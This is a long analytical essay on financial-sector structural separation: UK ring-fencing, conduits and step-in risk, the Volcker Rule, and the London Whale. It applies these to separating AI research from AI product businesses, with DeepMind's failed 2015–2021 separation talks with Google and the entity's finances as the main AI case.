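In March 2023 the government had to decide whether to apply the rules in an emergency. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, had collapsed after a run on its deposits. Customers of its British subsidiary began to withdraw their money too, even though the subsidiary was a separate company with its own capital.

The Bank of England first planned to put Silicon Valley Bank UK into insolvency. Over the weekend it arranged a sale instead, and on 13 March HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the subsidiary for £1. The subsidiary had about £6.7 billion of deposits and £5.5 billion of loans.

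Under the ring-fencing rules, HSBC's ring-fenced bank could normally support its new subsidiary, Silicon Valley Bank UK, only on arm's-length terms. The subsidiary would also have come under the restrictions after a transition period, because it now belonged to a group above the threshold. The Treasury used emergency powers in the Banking Act 2009 to change the law for this one purchase. The change allowed HSBC to provide cash on better than commercial terms and gave Silicon Valley Bank UK a lasting exemption from the restrictions, subject to conditions.

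The exemption was probably sensible, because the business was small compared with HSBC's retail bank and its customers kept access to their money without a government bail-out. But the arm's-length rule exists to stop a retail bank from propping up a weaker company in its group, and ministers lifted it within days because a strong ring-fenced bank was the most convenient rescuer. If an AI developer that supplied hospitals or tax offices were failing, a government might similarly find that the best rescuer was another developer's product entity, and that the ring-fence blocked the rescue.

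### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

The reforms of February 2025 raised the threshold and added some small exemptions. Ring-fenced banks could now buy minority stakes in small and medium-sized British firms, within a cap, and have exposures of up to £100,000 to otherwise prohibited financial institutions. They made little use of the first exemption. In 2026 the government proposed changes that go much further.

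| Subject | Rule in 2019 | Change in February 2025 | Proposal in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit threshold | £25 billion | £35 billion | Review every three years, starting in 2028 |
| Activity the regime otherwise forbids | Specific exceptions only | Small extra exemptions | Up to 10 per cent of credit-risk-weighted assets |
| Derivatives for customers | A list of simple types | Some additions, such as inflation swaps | Most types except the exotic ones |
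| Regular services from the rest of the group | Only from a dedicated service company | No change | Allowed, under general rules on continuity |
| Lending to the rest of the group | At arm's length, with capital held against it | No change | No change |

The most important financial change is the New Growth Allowance, which would let ring-fenced banks do a limited amount of otherwise prohibited business. A ring-fenced bank can lend to a growing company but cannot offer some of the more complicated products that the company may later need. The company then has to move to the group's investment bank or find another lender, and may pay more because neither can draw on the same cheap deposits. The allowance would let the ring-fenced bank keep the customer.

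The details are in a consultation paper of July 2026 with the same title as the May review, HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026). It sets the allowance at 10 per cent of the bank's credit-risk-weighted assets, which reflect the danger that borrowers will not repay. The new business counts towards the total from which the 10 per cent is calculated. Suppose a bank has £200 billion of existing credit-risk-weighted assets and adds *x* billion of new business that carries only credit risk. The limit is then:

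*x* ≤ 0.10 × (200 + *x*), so 0.90*x* ≤ 20 and *x* ≤ 22.2

The bank could therefore add about £22.2 billion, one-ninth of its existing total, instead of £20 billion. The Federal Reserve's revenue limit on banks' securities subsidiaries worked the same way.

Some of the new business would carry market risk, the danger that prices move against the bank. Market risk uses up the allowance but does not increase the total. If the new business were half credit risk and half market risk, the limit would be about £21.1 billion. Ring-fenced banks also have separate caps on market risk, and HM Treasury asks in its paper whether these caps would prevent banks from using the allowance as intended.

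Averaging could have a much larger effect than these differences. The Treasury proposes to average quarterly figures over 36 months for both the allowance and the business within it, so that short-term changes in a bank's size do not cause large swings in the limit. The bank in the example could then do no otherwise prohibited business for two years and hold almost £67 billion of it for a year, and its three-year average would still be £22.2 billion. Supervisors could object to such a concentration on other grounds, but the average alone would not prevent it.

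All these amounts are risk-weighted, so the loans themselves could be larger. The government says the allowance could unlock up to £80 billion of financing for British businesses and infrastructure. Banks would have to publish a breakdown by sector of how they use the allowance, and the share of customers served who are headquartered in the United Kingdom.

How much danger this adds depends on the bank's capital. If the bank in the example held capital worth 14 per cent of its enlarged total, it would have about £31 billion. If the new business consisted of loans that counted at their full value, losing half that value would cost the bank about £11 billion, more than a third of its capital. It would survive that loss alone, but losses of that size would probably come in a recession, when its mortgages were doing badly too.

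The Treasury proposes to replace the list of derivatives that ring-fenced banks can sell with a general test. The legislation currently names the permitted types, some of them only for terms of a few years. Under the new test, the banks could sell any derivative that does not attract an extra capital charge for exotic risks under the regulator's market-risk rules, which change in January 2027. They could still use derivatives only to serve customers and to manage their own risks. The Treasury also proposes to keep the requirement for observable market prices and the ban on derivatives based on cryptoassets, though it is asking what effect they have. The test would need less updating than a list, but it relies on a rule with a different purpose, so a later change to the capital charge could also change which derivatives the banks can sell.

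The list of permitted borrowers would also grow. Ring-fenced banks could lend to regulated investment funds for the general public, to vehicles that package loans to small firms, and to some funds supported by public bodies such as the British Business Bank. A debt fund would qualify if a public body had more than a 10 per cent stake when it made its commitment, and would still qualify if the public body later sold some of that stake. The Treasury considered but rejected a simpler exemption for all firms that deal only as agents for their customers, because many firms that work almost entirely for clients have to briefly buy securities in their own name before passing them on.

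#### Shared staff and systems

The remaining change concerns services such as property management, legal advice and risk analysis. At present a ring-fenced bank cannot regularly receive these from the rest of its group, except from a company set up only to provide services. The rule exists because the failure of the investment bank might otherwise leave the retail bank without people or systems it needs. It has no exception for minor services. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that junior lawyers cannot work for both sides of the ring-fence, and that a retail bank cannot use the investment bank's market-risk experts even for its own hedging.

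The regulator proposes to delete this rule, along with a related one on services for deposit-taking. Linklaters' *PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the proposed deletion as the most significant operational reform since the regime began. The regulator argues that newer rules, which also apply to banks that are not ring-fenced, now serve the same purpose more flexibly. Banks must identify the critical services they receive and have contracts that keep those services going if another part of the group fails. A group company that provides critical services must hold enough liquid assets to cover at least two months of its overheads.

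The retail bank would then depend less on its own staff and systems and more on contracts with a company that might be failing. That is a reasonable risk if the authorities can keep the failing company running while they restructure it, but the contracts might be hard to enforce if the company went into ordinary insolvency. The HM Treasury review says that insolvency is no longer the central scenario, but that nobody can fully rule it out. No British banking group as large as these five has yet been through the modern resolution regime, so the reform would make the ring-fence, which is also untested, depend more heavily on that regime.

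AI companies would face a harder version of this choice, because their research and products can share engineers, software and computing clusters. A strict rule on shared services would force them to duplicate expensive equipment. A rule that relied on contracts would cost much less and might be enough to keep a service running through a bankruptcy. But it would do little for containment, since a dangerous model could still run on machines that both entities used.

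The government refused one request from some banks, which wanted the retail bank to be able to fund the rest of the group without holding capital against the risk. They argued that surplus deposits could be put to better use outside the fence. Other banks worried that this would undermine both the separation and depositors' confidence in it. The government decided that the change would make each side more dependent on the other's finances and make core services harder to protect in a failure. The limits on moving money across the fence would therefore stay, but the two sides could share staff and systems more freely.

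#### Where the reforms stand

Under the Financial Services and Markets Bill, the regulator would no longer have to make a ring-fencing rule where other rules already achieve the same purpose. The bill would also replace "insolvency" with the broader term "failure" in the statutory purposes, as Stockwood explained. The government plans to move much of the detail on forbidden activities from legislation into the regulator's rulebook, where the regulator could waive or modify it for individual banks. US regulators gained similar freedom from a vague phrase in the Glass-Steagall Act, whereas the UK Parliament would grant it explicitly and would have to approve the transfers.

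The bill had passed the House of Lords and was still in committee in the House of Commons on 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). The Treasury's consultation closed on 8 September and the regulator's on 14 October, and both bodies plan to complete their changes in 2027. The Conservative Party has said its next government would repeal ring-fencing altogether.

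## Off-balance-sheet vehicles and the Volcker Rule: how risk crossed legal lines

A promise to lend can carry losses across a ring-fence, just as a loan between sister companies can. Before the 2008 financial crisis, large American and European banks made such promises to legally separate companies that together held more than a trillion dollars of assets, and regulators let the banks hold little or no capital against most of them.

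### How the vehicles saved capital

The most common of these companies was the conduit, a shell that a bank set up and managed solely to hold financial assets. The bank usually kept these assets off its balance sheet, meaning that it did not count them as its own. According to *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), the typical conduit bought mortgages, other loans and securities backed by loans, most of which took three to five years to pay off. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is debt secured on those assets and usually due within 30 days. When one batch came due, the conduit sold another to repay it.

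The buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted something about as safe as a bank deposit, so the bank guaranteed the paper. Under a credit guarantee, it had to repay investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets. Regulators required as much capital for this as for owning the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay investors only if the assets were not in default. American regulators regarded this as protection against a temporary shortage of buyers. They required no capital for it at first, and from 2004 a tenth of the normal amount.

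In practice the two guarantees protected investors almost equally well. Contracts for liquidity guarantees defined default by slow-changing measures, such as the share of borrowers who had fallen behind or a credit rating below investment grade. The commercial paper came due much faster, so investors who heard bad news could decline to buy the next batch and collect their money from the bank before the assets officially counted as in default.

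Suppose a conduit holds $10 billion of company loans. If the bank held the loans itself, an 8 per cent requirement would mean $800 million of capital. If it instead gives the conduit a liquidity guarantee, it needs $80 million. Acharya and colleagues assume that shareholders expect a return about 5 percentage points a year higher than lenders do, so the extra cost of using capital is $40 million a year if the bank holds the loans and $4 million if it guarantees the conduit. The few banks that published figures earned fees of roughly 0.1 per cent, which would be $10 million here. The bank therefore makes about $6 million a year from the conduit under the lighter requirement and would lose $30 million under the full one.

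If the loans then lose 5 per cent of their value and investors pull out, the bank has to buy the loans at full price. It loses $500 million, more than six times the capital it held against the guarantee.

This arithmetic suggests that banks used conduits to save capital, and their behavior supports that. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Among large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their assets issued more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. Credit guarantees, which protected investors at least as well but saved no capital, showed no such pattern. If banks had wanted conduits mainly as investments, the pattern would probably not have been limited to the guarantees that saved capital.

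Regulators had a chance to close the gap after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles, went bankrupt in 2001. The American accounting standards body responded by telling banks to put conduits on their balance sheets, but in July 2004 the bank regulators permanently excluded those assets from the main capital calculation. A second requirement, based on a bank's total assets, could still have applied, but banks avoided it by selling outsiders notes that would absorb a conduit's expected losses. These losses were tiny because defaults had been rare, and one estimate put the notes at 0.1 per cent of conduit assets. Citibank restructured two large conduits in this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

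### Who paid when investors left

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest premium on overnight asset-backed commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The amount of asset-backed commercial paper outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

Acharya and colleagues used announcements by the rating agency Moody's to identify which conduits had failed to repay investors by the end of 2008. Only 2.5 per cent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 defaulted, and none of the defaulted paper had a credit or liquidity guarantee. There were no public figures for losses on the underlying assets, so the economists assumed loss rates of 5 and 15 per cent. On those assumptions, the sponsors, mostly commercial banks, lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while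 outside investors lost between about $2 billion and $5 billion. The totals are rough, but the split between sponsors and investors depends much less on the assumed rate, because it reflects which investors were repaid.

The guarantees were ruinous for some smaller banks. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank with $1.3 billion of core capital, sponsored conduits with $12.5 billion of commercial paper. It needed a bail-out eight days after BNP Paribas's announcement.

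Most of this was contractual, since the banks had agreed to pay. Voluntary rescues, or implicit support, mattered more for structured investment vehicles, which resembled conduits but also issued longer-term debt that the sponsoring bank did not guarantee.

Citigroup advised seven of these vehicles and had committed to buy up to $10 billion of their commercial paper. By the end of October 2007 it had given them $7.6 billion, according to Shvartsman's *Citigroup Gave Its SIVs $7.6 Bln*. In December, after rating agencies warned that they might downgrade the vehicles' debt, the bank went well beyond that commitment. It announced a facility to support repayment of their senior debt and put $49 billion of their assets on its balance sheet (*Citi Commits Support Facility for Citi-Advised SIVs*, 2007).

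HSBC (2007) had announced a similar rescue in November. It took about $45 billion of assets from two vehicles onto its balance sheet and offered the vehicles up to $35 billion of funding. Their junior investors would still bear losses from actual defaults, so HSBC expected no material effect on its earnings. The support replaced funding that had disappeared and was meant to spare the vehicles from selling good assets in a bad market. Such a rescue can be cheap for a strong bank, but legal separation had not protected HSBC from the vehicles' funding problems.

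Bank regulators now call this danger step-in risk. The guidelines in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Step-in risk* (2026) require banks to look for separate companies they might feel compelled to rescue and to report the results to their supervisors. One warning sign is that investors accept less interest than the company's assets justify, which suggests they expect a rescue. The guidelines do not impose an automatic capital charge. A bank can exclude a type of company on legal grounds only if an enforceable, generally applicable law prohibits support, not just a contract or industry standard.

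That is a demanding test, but the events of 2007 justify it. A bank with no contractual duty to help can still choose to do so. Similarly, an AI company's product entity could pay the research entity's debts even if it had no obligation to. To protect customers, a law would probably have to forbid such payments.

#### Risk moving inside Citigroup

Risk also moved between Citigroup's own subsidiaries. The OCC (2010), the federal regulator of national banks, described two routes in a submission to the commission investigating the crisis.

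The first began in the group's securities firm, which packaged mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations. These divide the payments from a pool of debts among investors in order of priority. Citibank, the insured bank, supported the deals with "liquidity puts", promises to provide funding if investors stopped buying the vehicles' commercial paper. Early deals contained high-quality mortgages, but later ones included riskier subprime loans. When the market froze, Citibank took on $25 billion of exposure to the deals.

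The second route was even more direct. Another affiliate held about 80 per cent of the leveraged syndicated loans and bridge loans that Citigroup was arranging. These were mostly loans to heavily indebted companies, and Citigroup meant to sell them to other investors. It had raised its limit for loans awaiting sale from $35 billion to $50 billion in 2006, then to $100 billion in 2007. When buyers disappeared in mid-2007, the affiliate had too little capital and cash to keep the loans, so management moved them onto Citibank's balance sheet. Some later lost much of their value.

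The OCC's account shows a weakness in supervising a group one company at a time. The OCC was responsible for the bank that made the promises but had only limited powers to examine the affiliates whose business determined how dangerous those promises were. The commission was examining the OCC's performance, however, so the OCC had a reason to emphasise how much of the business lay outside its authority.

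An AI company could connect its entities in much the same way. For example, if the product entity guaranteed the research entity's data-centre leases, a failed training programme could bankrupt the product entity, even if the two had separate boards and accounts.

### The Volcker Rule's distinction between trades

After the crisis, Congress tried to remove some risky business from banking groups altogether. The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, forbids most banks with federally insured deposits from proprietary trading, which broadly means short-term trading for their own profit. It also limits their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. The ban applies to every company in the group, so a bank cannot comply by moving its traders to a sister company, as it could under a ring-fence.

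But Congress did not want to stop banks from trading for customers or protecting themselves against losses. The rule therefore allows market-making, in which a dealer stands ready to buy securities from customers or sell securities to them. It also allows hedging, in which a bank takes a position that should gain when something else it owns loses value.

Under the Volcker Rule, a permitted trade and a forbidden one can look identical. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of a company's bonds from a pension fund on Monday. The bank is making a market if it expects to sell them to an insurer later in the week, speculating if it keeps them because a trader thinks the price will rise, and hedging if it bought them to offset a bet against the same company elsewhere in the bank. The price, the seller and the bonds are the same in all three cases, and the trader may have more than one reason for buying.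 Even a market-maker gains or loses from price changes while it holds the bonds.

Congress left five agencies to work out how to tell these trades apart in 2010, much as it had left "engaged principally" undefined in 1933. The agencies issued their rule in December 2013, and it relied partly on evidence of what a trader was likely to be doing. For market-making, the main test was whether a desk's holdings matched the demand it could reasonably expect from customers in the near term. A desk whose customers usually bought $20 million of a bond each week would have trouble justifying holdings of $500 million. Large trading banks also had to report figures such as how quickly each desk's holdings turned over and how much of its trading was with customers.

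Banks complained that the tests were complicated and could make ordinary trades look suspicious. In 2019 the agencies simplified them.

| Subject | Rule in 2013 | Change in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions held for less than 60 days | Presumed to be short-term trading unless the bank showed otherwise | Presumption removed; longer holdings generally presumed not to be |
| Market-making | Holdings based on a demonstrable analysis of expected customer demand | Presumed to comply if the desk sets suitable internal limits and stays within them |
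| Hedging | Specific risks identified, with analysis of whether the hedge would offset them | Specific risks still identified, but no required correlation analysis |
| Banks with little trading | A simpler compliance programme for smaller banks | Presumed to comply if trading assets and liabilities are below $1 billion |

In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with no more than $10 billion of assets from the Volcker Rule. In 2020 regulators let banks invest in more kinds of funds, including some that make loans or invest in start-ups.

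The 2019 changes reduced the cost of proving that ordinary business was lawful, which helped banks that did little trading. They also made the rule depend more on limits that banks set for themselves. Supervisors can review those limits and challenge a desk that keeps raising them, but they cannot tell from a limit why a trader bought something. Internal limits had already worked badly at one of the largest banks.

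### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on derivatives that the bank described as a hedge. The office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for other business. Market participants called its London trader the "London Whale" because his trades were large enough to move prices.

The Chief Investment Office's portfolio of credit derivatives began with a plausible purpose. It was supposed to pay out when companies the bank lent to got into trouble, offsetting the bank's losses. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that the bank could not produce records from the following five years showing which assets or risks the portfolio protected, or how anyone had decided on its size.

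In December 2011 the bank told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets so that the bank would need less capital. Instead of selling risky positions, which was the usual way to do this, the traders added contracts that would gain if companies' credit improved, intending them to offset the insurance already in the portfolio. They added so many that the whole portfolio became a bet on improving credit. It no longer hedged the bank's loans, because it would lose money in the same conditions as they would.

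The portfolio's net notional size (the face value of its contracts after some offsetting) rose from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, then to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. An examiner at the OCC called the portfolio a "make believe voodoo magic 'composite hedge'". Senator John McCain, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told reporters the bank had mislabelled proprietary trading as a hedge, according to Dawn.

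The unit had many internal risk limits, but between January and April 2012 it breached its limits and advisories more than 330 times. In February one risk measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss, and staff dismissed the projection as "garbage". When the portfolio exceeded another limit, the bank adopted a new model that halved the measured risk.

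The Volcker Rule was not yet final, so this was not a failure of the rule in operation. The bank still claimed that the trades were consistent with it. The 2013 tests would have made that claim hard to defend, because they required a hedge to relate to specific, identifiable risks, and the bank could not say which risks the trades were meant to hedge. The subcommittee recommended that banks document hedges when they make them, and the agencies required this for some types of hedges.

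Documentation alone would not have been enough, because a trader can record a sensible reason in January and hold a different position by March without making any single trade that looks like a change of purpose. An examiner would need to keep checking whether the whole portfolio still gained when the loans lost value. JPMorgan gave the OCC almost no information about the portfolio before newspapers wrote about it in April, and the OCC failed to follow up on the risk reports it did receive.

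### Studies of the Volcker Rule

*Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (Keppo and Korte, 2016) compares American banking groups affected by the Volcker Rule with others after the rule was announced. The affected groups cut their trading books relative to total assets by 2.34 per cent more than the others, but their overall risk did not fall.

Keppo and Korte found that banking groups affected by the Volcker Rule had made the returns on their assets riskier. They also found some evidence that these groups took more risk in their remaining trading and hedged less of their ordinary banking business. Keppo and Korte's explanation is that a bank targets a certain level of risk, so if a law takes away one source, the bank finds another.

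Simple arithmetic suggests that cutting trading might not have made much difference anyway. Take a bank with 95 per cent of its assets in loans, whose annual return typically varies by 2 percentage points, and 5 per cent in a trading book that varies by 10 points. If the two are unrelated, the typical variation of the whole bank is:

√[(0.95 × 2)² + (0.05 × 10)²] ≈ 1.965 percentage points

If the bank cuts the trading book to 3 per cent and puts the money into the same kind of loans, the result is about 1.963 points. The book was risky, but it was small and often gained when the loans lost, so shrinking it hardly changes the total. A bank whose trading book mostly hedged its loans could become riskier without it. The example leaves out rare, catastrophic losses, which were a major reason for the rule.

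*Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021), a later study, gives a more favourable picture of the trading itself. It uses confidential weekly data on banks' trading profits. If a desk's profits regularly rise with the stock market, the desk is probably betting on shares as well as earning fees from customers. The study found that American banks had large exposures of this kind before the Volcker Rule and reduced them afterwards. It also found exposures to credit and currencies.

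This partly contradicts Keppo and Korte's evidence of greater trading risk, but not their finding on total risk, because a bank can stop betting on shares and still lend to weaker companies. The studies also cover different periods. Keppo and Korte measured the response to an announcement, while Falato and colleagues observed banks for years after the rule took effect. Together, the two studies suggest that the rule changed the behaviour it targeted, but they give no good reason to think that it made banks safer overall. In a column on their research, *Full compliance?*, Keppo and Korte noted that earlier work on separating commercial and investment banking had not reached a consensus on risk either.

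There is also evidence that the Volcker Rule hurt customers. When a rating agency downgrades a company's bonds, some investors have to sell them, and dealers usually buy the bonds and hold them until other buyers appear. Those holdings can look like speculation. Bao, O'Hara and Zhou (2018), in *The Volcker Rule and corporate bond market making in times of stress*, found that downgraded bonds became harder to trade after the rule. Dealers subject to the rule did less market-making, and other dealers did not make up the difference.

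An earlier version of the study, *The Volcker Rule and Market-Making in Times of Stress* (2016), gave a slightly more positive account of the other dealers, reporting that they had provided some additional liquidity. Both versions found that trading in stressed bonds had become harder overall.

The higher capital requirements introduced in those years could also have made banks less willing to hold bonds. Bao and colleagues therefore looked at dealers that the new capital rules and stress tests did not constrain. Those dealers had changed their behaviour too, which points to the Volcker Rule. *The effects of the Volcker rule on corporate bond trading* (2019), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, noted that such checks depend on balance-sheet measures or broad stress-test results, and it used features of the rule to get a cleaner comparison. Bui also points out in *The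 effects of revenue diversification on financial stability* that banks could change their behaviour while the agencies were still writing the rule. A comparison of the years before and after the rule formally began would miss part of its effect.

### Return, relabelling and migration

The two cases involve different kinds of regulatory arbitrage, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. Banks moved assets into conduits and structured investment vehicles, which were separate companies, but the risk returned to the parent bank. The most direct remedy is to make the parent hold capital as if it still owned the assets, as Spain and Portugal did. A stricter definition of a hedge would not have helped with these vehicles.

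The London Whale was a case of *relabelling*, in which a firm keeps doing something restricted but describes it as something permitted. More capital in a subsidiary would not have revealed what the portfolio was for. Britain avoids much of this problem by keeping both speculation and market-making out of the retail bank, which may be one reason the Skeoch review found no circumvention. However, this also forces some useful business out of the retail bank.

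AI research would be at least as easy to relabel. A developer could describe the same training run as an improvement to its chatbot or as research into new capabilities, and both descriptions could be true. Regulators would depend heavily on the company's own records if the law were based on purpose. A rule based on something measurable, such as the computing power used, would leave less to argue about but would also cover some harmless work.

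With *migration*, the activity moves to firms that the rule does not cover. The bond-market studies are better evidence of this than the size of non-bank finance, but they disagree about how much business moved to dealers outside the rule. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, put non-bank financial assets at about $257 trillion at the end of 2024, just over half of the world's total. By itself, that figure is very weak evidence about the Volcker Rule, because it includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, and covers many countries that have no such rule.

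Supporters of the rule can reply that it was partly meant to move speculation out of banks, so traders leaving for hedge funds are a sign of success. Congress wanted banks with insured deposits to stop speculating, but it did not try to abolish speculation. If a hedge fund makes the same bet with its investors' money, the deposit insurer is not responsible for the loss.

I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but the risk can come back through lending.

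In March 2021 Archegos, a private investment firm not covered by the Volcker Rule, collapsed after making huge bets on shares with borrowed money. Credit Suisse, one of its lenders, lost about $5.5 billion. By 2025, American banks' loans to non-bank financial firms exceeded $1 trillion. A bank that lends to such a firm is still better protected than an owner, because the firm's investors lose their money first and the bank can demand collateral, but the protection depends on how much the bank lends and on what terms.

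For AI, the value of this reply depends on the purpose of the separation. If the aim is to protect customers, a law that pushes expensive, speculative research out of companies that hospitals and public offices rely on may have succeeded, provided those companies do not lend to or guarantee the firms that take over the research. If the aim is containment, moving the research to another firm does not make the model less dangerous, and it could increase the risk if the new firm has weaker security or is in a country with no comparable law.

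## DeepMind's failed plan to split research from products inside Google

Legislators imposed the bank separations on mostly unwilling owners. In the closest AI case, the managers of DeepMind, a research laboratory, asked its owner, Google, for a separation. Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Google bought the laboratory in 2014. The negotiations over a separation lasted about six years and ended in 2021 without one. DeepMind has since moved closer to Google's products.

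Sebastian Mallaby recounts the talks in his 2026 biography of Hassabis, excerpted in Colossus. Hassabis was one of the negotiators, so the book probably shows events mainly from his side, but Google's filings and announcements are an independent source on how close the two businesses became.

### The offers of 2015 to 2018

DeepMind's founders gave up ownership because their research needed a great deal of money and computing power. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Mallaby's book, notes that the sale gave Hassabis a cash-rich parent company, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack.

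The founders tried to keep some control through a contract. Google and DeepMind signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, according to a 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843 that 9to5Google covered at the time. The agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The magazine relied on a person familiar with the deal.

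That promise gave the board great power over AGI, which was a distant prospect, but no comparable power over the models DeepMind would build before then. Somebody would also have had to decide when AGI had arrived, a problem that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft raised too. Meanwhile, Google owned DeepMind and paid for its work.

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which would hold Google and a collection of more experimental businesses. According to Mallaby, DeepMind received an offer of semi-independence that year, under which it would have a board of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

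A majority on such a board would have been five votes. If the DeepMind and Alphabet members each voted together, either side would have needed two of the three independents to win. Alphabet could not have released a model that DeepMind's members and two independents opposed. The independents would have decided any dispute between the two sides, so it would have mattered greatly who appointed them and who could dismiss them. Even if the board had the right to refuse Alphabet's requests, it would still have needed Alphabet's money the following year.

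Google reasonably objected that AI was central to its products. A self-driving car company could leave the group without affecting Google's search engine, but AI already helped run the business that paid for everything else. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 describes AI as having been foundational to its advertising for more than a decade, which goes back to about the time of the offer.

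In 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made a counter-proposal that Google absorb DeepMind's applied work (putting AI into products) and that the AGI research move to a separate organisation. A technology licence would connect the two. This closely resembled a split between a research entity and a product entity, and it addressed Google's objection by letting the company keep what its products needed.

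It also shifted the argument from the board to the terms of the licence. Suppose the separate laboratory had trained a language model in 2020 that could write essays, answer questions and improve search results. The model would have been both a step towards AGI and an obvious product. A licence that obliged the laboratory to hand over everything commercially useful would have let Google release the model even if the researchers thought it unsafe. But if the laboratory could have refused, Google would have been paying for research it might never be able to use.

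By 2018 the two sides had reached terms under which Google would provide $15 billion over ten years. An average of $1.5 billion a year was a huge sum for an AI laboratory at the time. In June 2025, however, Babu and Cai of Reuters put Alphabet's expected AI-related capital spending for that year at $75 billion, so the whole ten-year commitment would have covered about ten weeks of it. Much of that spending serves customers and not research, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an independent DeepMind would have had to ask for more money well before 2028, and Google could then have reopened the terms.

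### The end of the talks in 2021

The 2018 terms never became a working separation. Alphabet called off the negotiations in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. The Journal reported that they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

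That aim is closest to commercial insulation but goes further, because the founders wanted to change who had the final say. A research division can be well protected from the sales department and still belong entirely to one company. The founders' plan would have done much less for containment, because the licence was supposed to transfer technology from the laboratory to Google.

A 2015 proposal would have given Alphabet a third of the seats on DeepMind's board. In 2021, after the talks ended, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. That is a poor arrangement if the worry is that the owner will push too hard for products.

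Alphabet did allow one separation in 2021, when DeepMind spun out Isomorphic Labs to apply its research on protein structure to drug discovery. Sifted describes Isomorphic as an independent lab. It is one of Alphabet's "Other Bets", which operate as independent companies, some with outside investors and independent board members. Alphabet was therefore willing to share control of some ambitious research businesses. But DeepMind's general-purpose models were much more closely related to search and advertising than Isomorphic's drug discovery work was.

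### A separate company without independence

DeepMind had been a separate legal company all along. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 cover DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company with its own registration number, auditor and balance sheet. Another British company in the Alphabet group owns its only share.

DeepMind Technologies had a turnover of £1,325 million in 2024, all from research and development for other companies in the Alphabet group, which it billed at cost plus a margin. But other Alphabet companies employed everyone who did the research, and charged DeepMind Technologies £1,012 million for their time, out of its total expenses of £1,114 million.

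That left about £100 million for everything else, too little to train frontier models. The company's equipment had a book value of £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy during the year, an average of about 0.85 megawatts. That would be reasonable for large offices but is far below what a cluster for training frontier models needs, so the training computers must have been elsewhere in the group.

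A British ring-fenced bank is also a subsidiary, but the law gives it much more to stand on.

| | Ring-fenced bank | DeepMind Technologies in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | At least half independent, excluding the chair | Two, with no rule that either must be independent |
| Customers | The public and businesses | Other Alphabet companies |
| Financial strength | Must meet capital and liquidity requirements on its own | Relied on a written assurance of support from Google |
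| Money owed by the group | Lent at arm's length, with capital held against it | £459 million, two-thirds of its total assets |

Google's assurance covered at least twelve months from July 2025. Parents often give subsidiaries such assurances, and DeepMind was profitable, so none of this suggests that it was in trouble. But if Google had stopped buying its research, DeepMind could have covered about six months of expenses from its net assets, and only if its sister companies had repaid what they owed it.

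Hassabis was not one of the two directors. The legal company also differed from the organisation people call Google DeepMind, which includes staff in California. The difference is clearest in the accounts, where the directors reported that the 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google's other main AI research team "had no impact on the operations of the company", although it was the largest reorganisation in the laboratory's history.

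A law that only required AI research to take place in a separate subsidiary could therefore require almost no changes at a company like Google. It would also need to cover who employs the researchers, who owns the computers, who sits on the board and who else may buy the work. British bank law had to deal with similar questions because the separate bank, unlike DeepMind Technologies, was supposed to be able to survive without the rest of its group.

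### The merger of 2023 and the reorganisation of 2026

At the time of the talks, Google had a second AI research group, Google Brain, which worked more closely with Google's products than DeepMind did. In April 2023, Alphabet's *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics in our Q1 2023* (2023) announced that Brain and DeepMind would combine as Google DeepMind to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a few months earlier, which alarmed Google's management because it seemed to threaten the search business.

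Alphabet had already changed how it reported DeepMind in its accounts. Until the end of 2022 it reported DeepMind under Other Bets, alongside businesses such as the self-driving car company Waymo. From the first quarter of 2023 it included DeepMind's costs in the group's central costs, because DeepMind was working more and more with Google's own businesses. The annual report for 2025 says that Alphabet has centralised the development of "the frontier models that serve our businesses", and that its early AI investments started as moonshots, its term for long-shot projects, and are now part of its core products. By then all 15 of its products with more than half a billion users relied on Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models.

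Google's reporting lines also brought research closer to products. In June 2025 Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took on a second job as Google's chief AI architect. He reported to Pichai in the new job and still reported to Hassabis in the old one. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California, and Pichai's memo said he would help Google bring its models into products faster.

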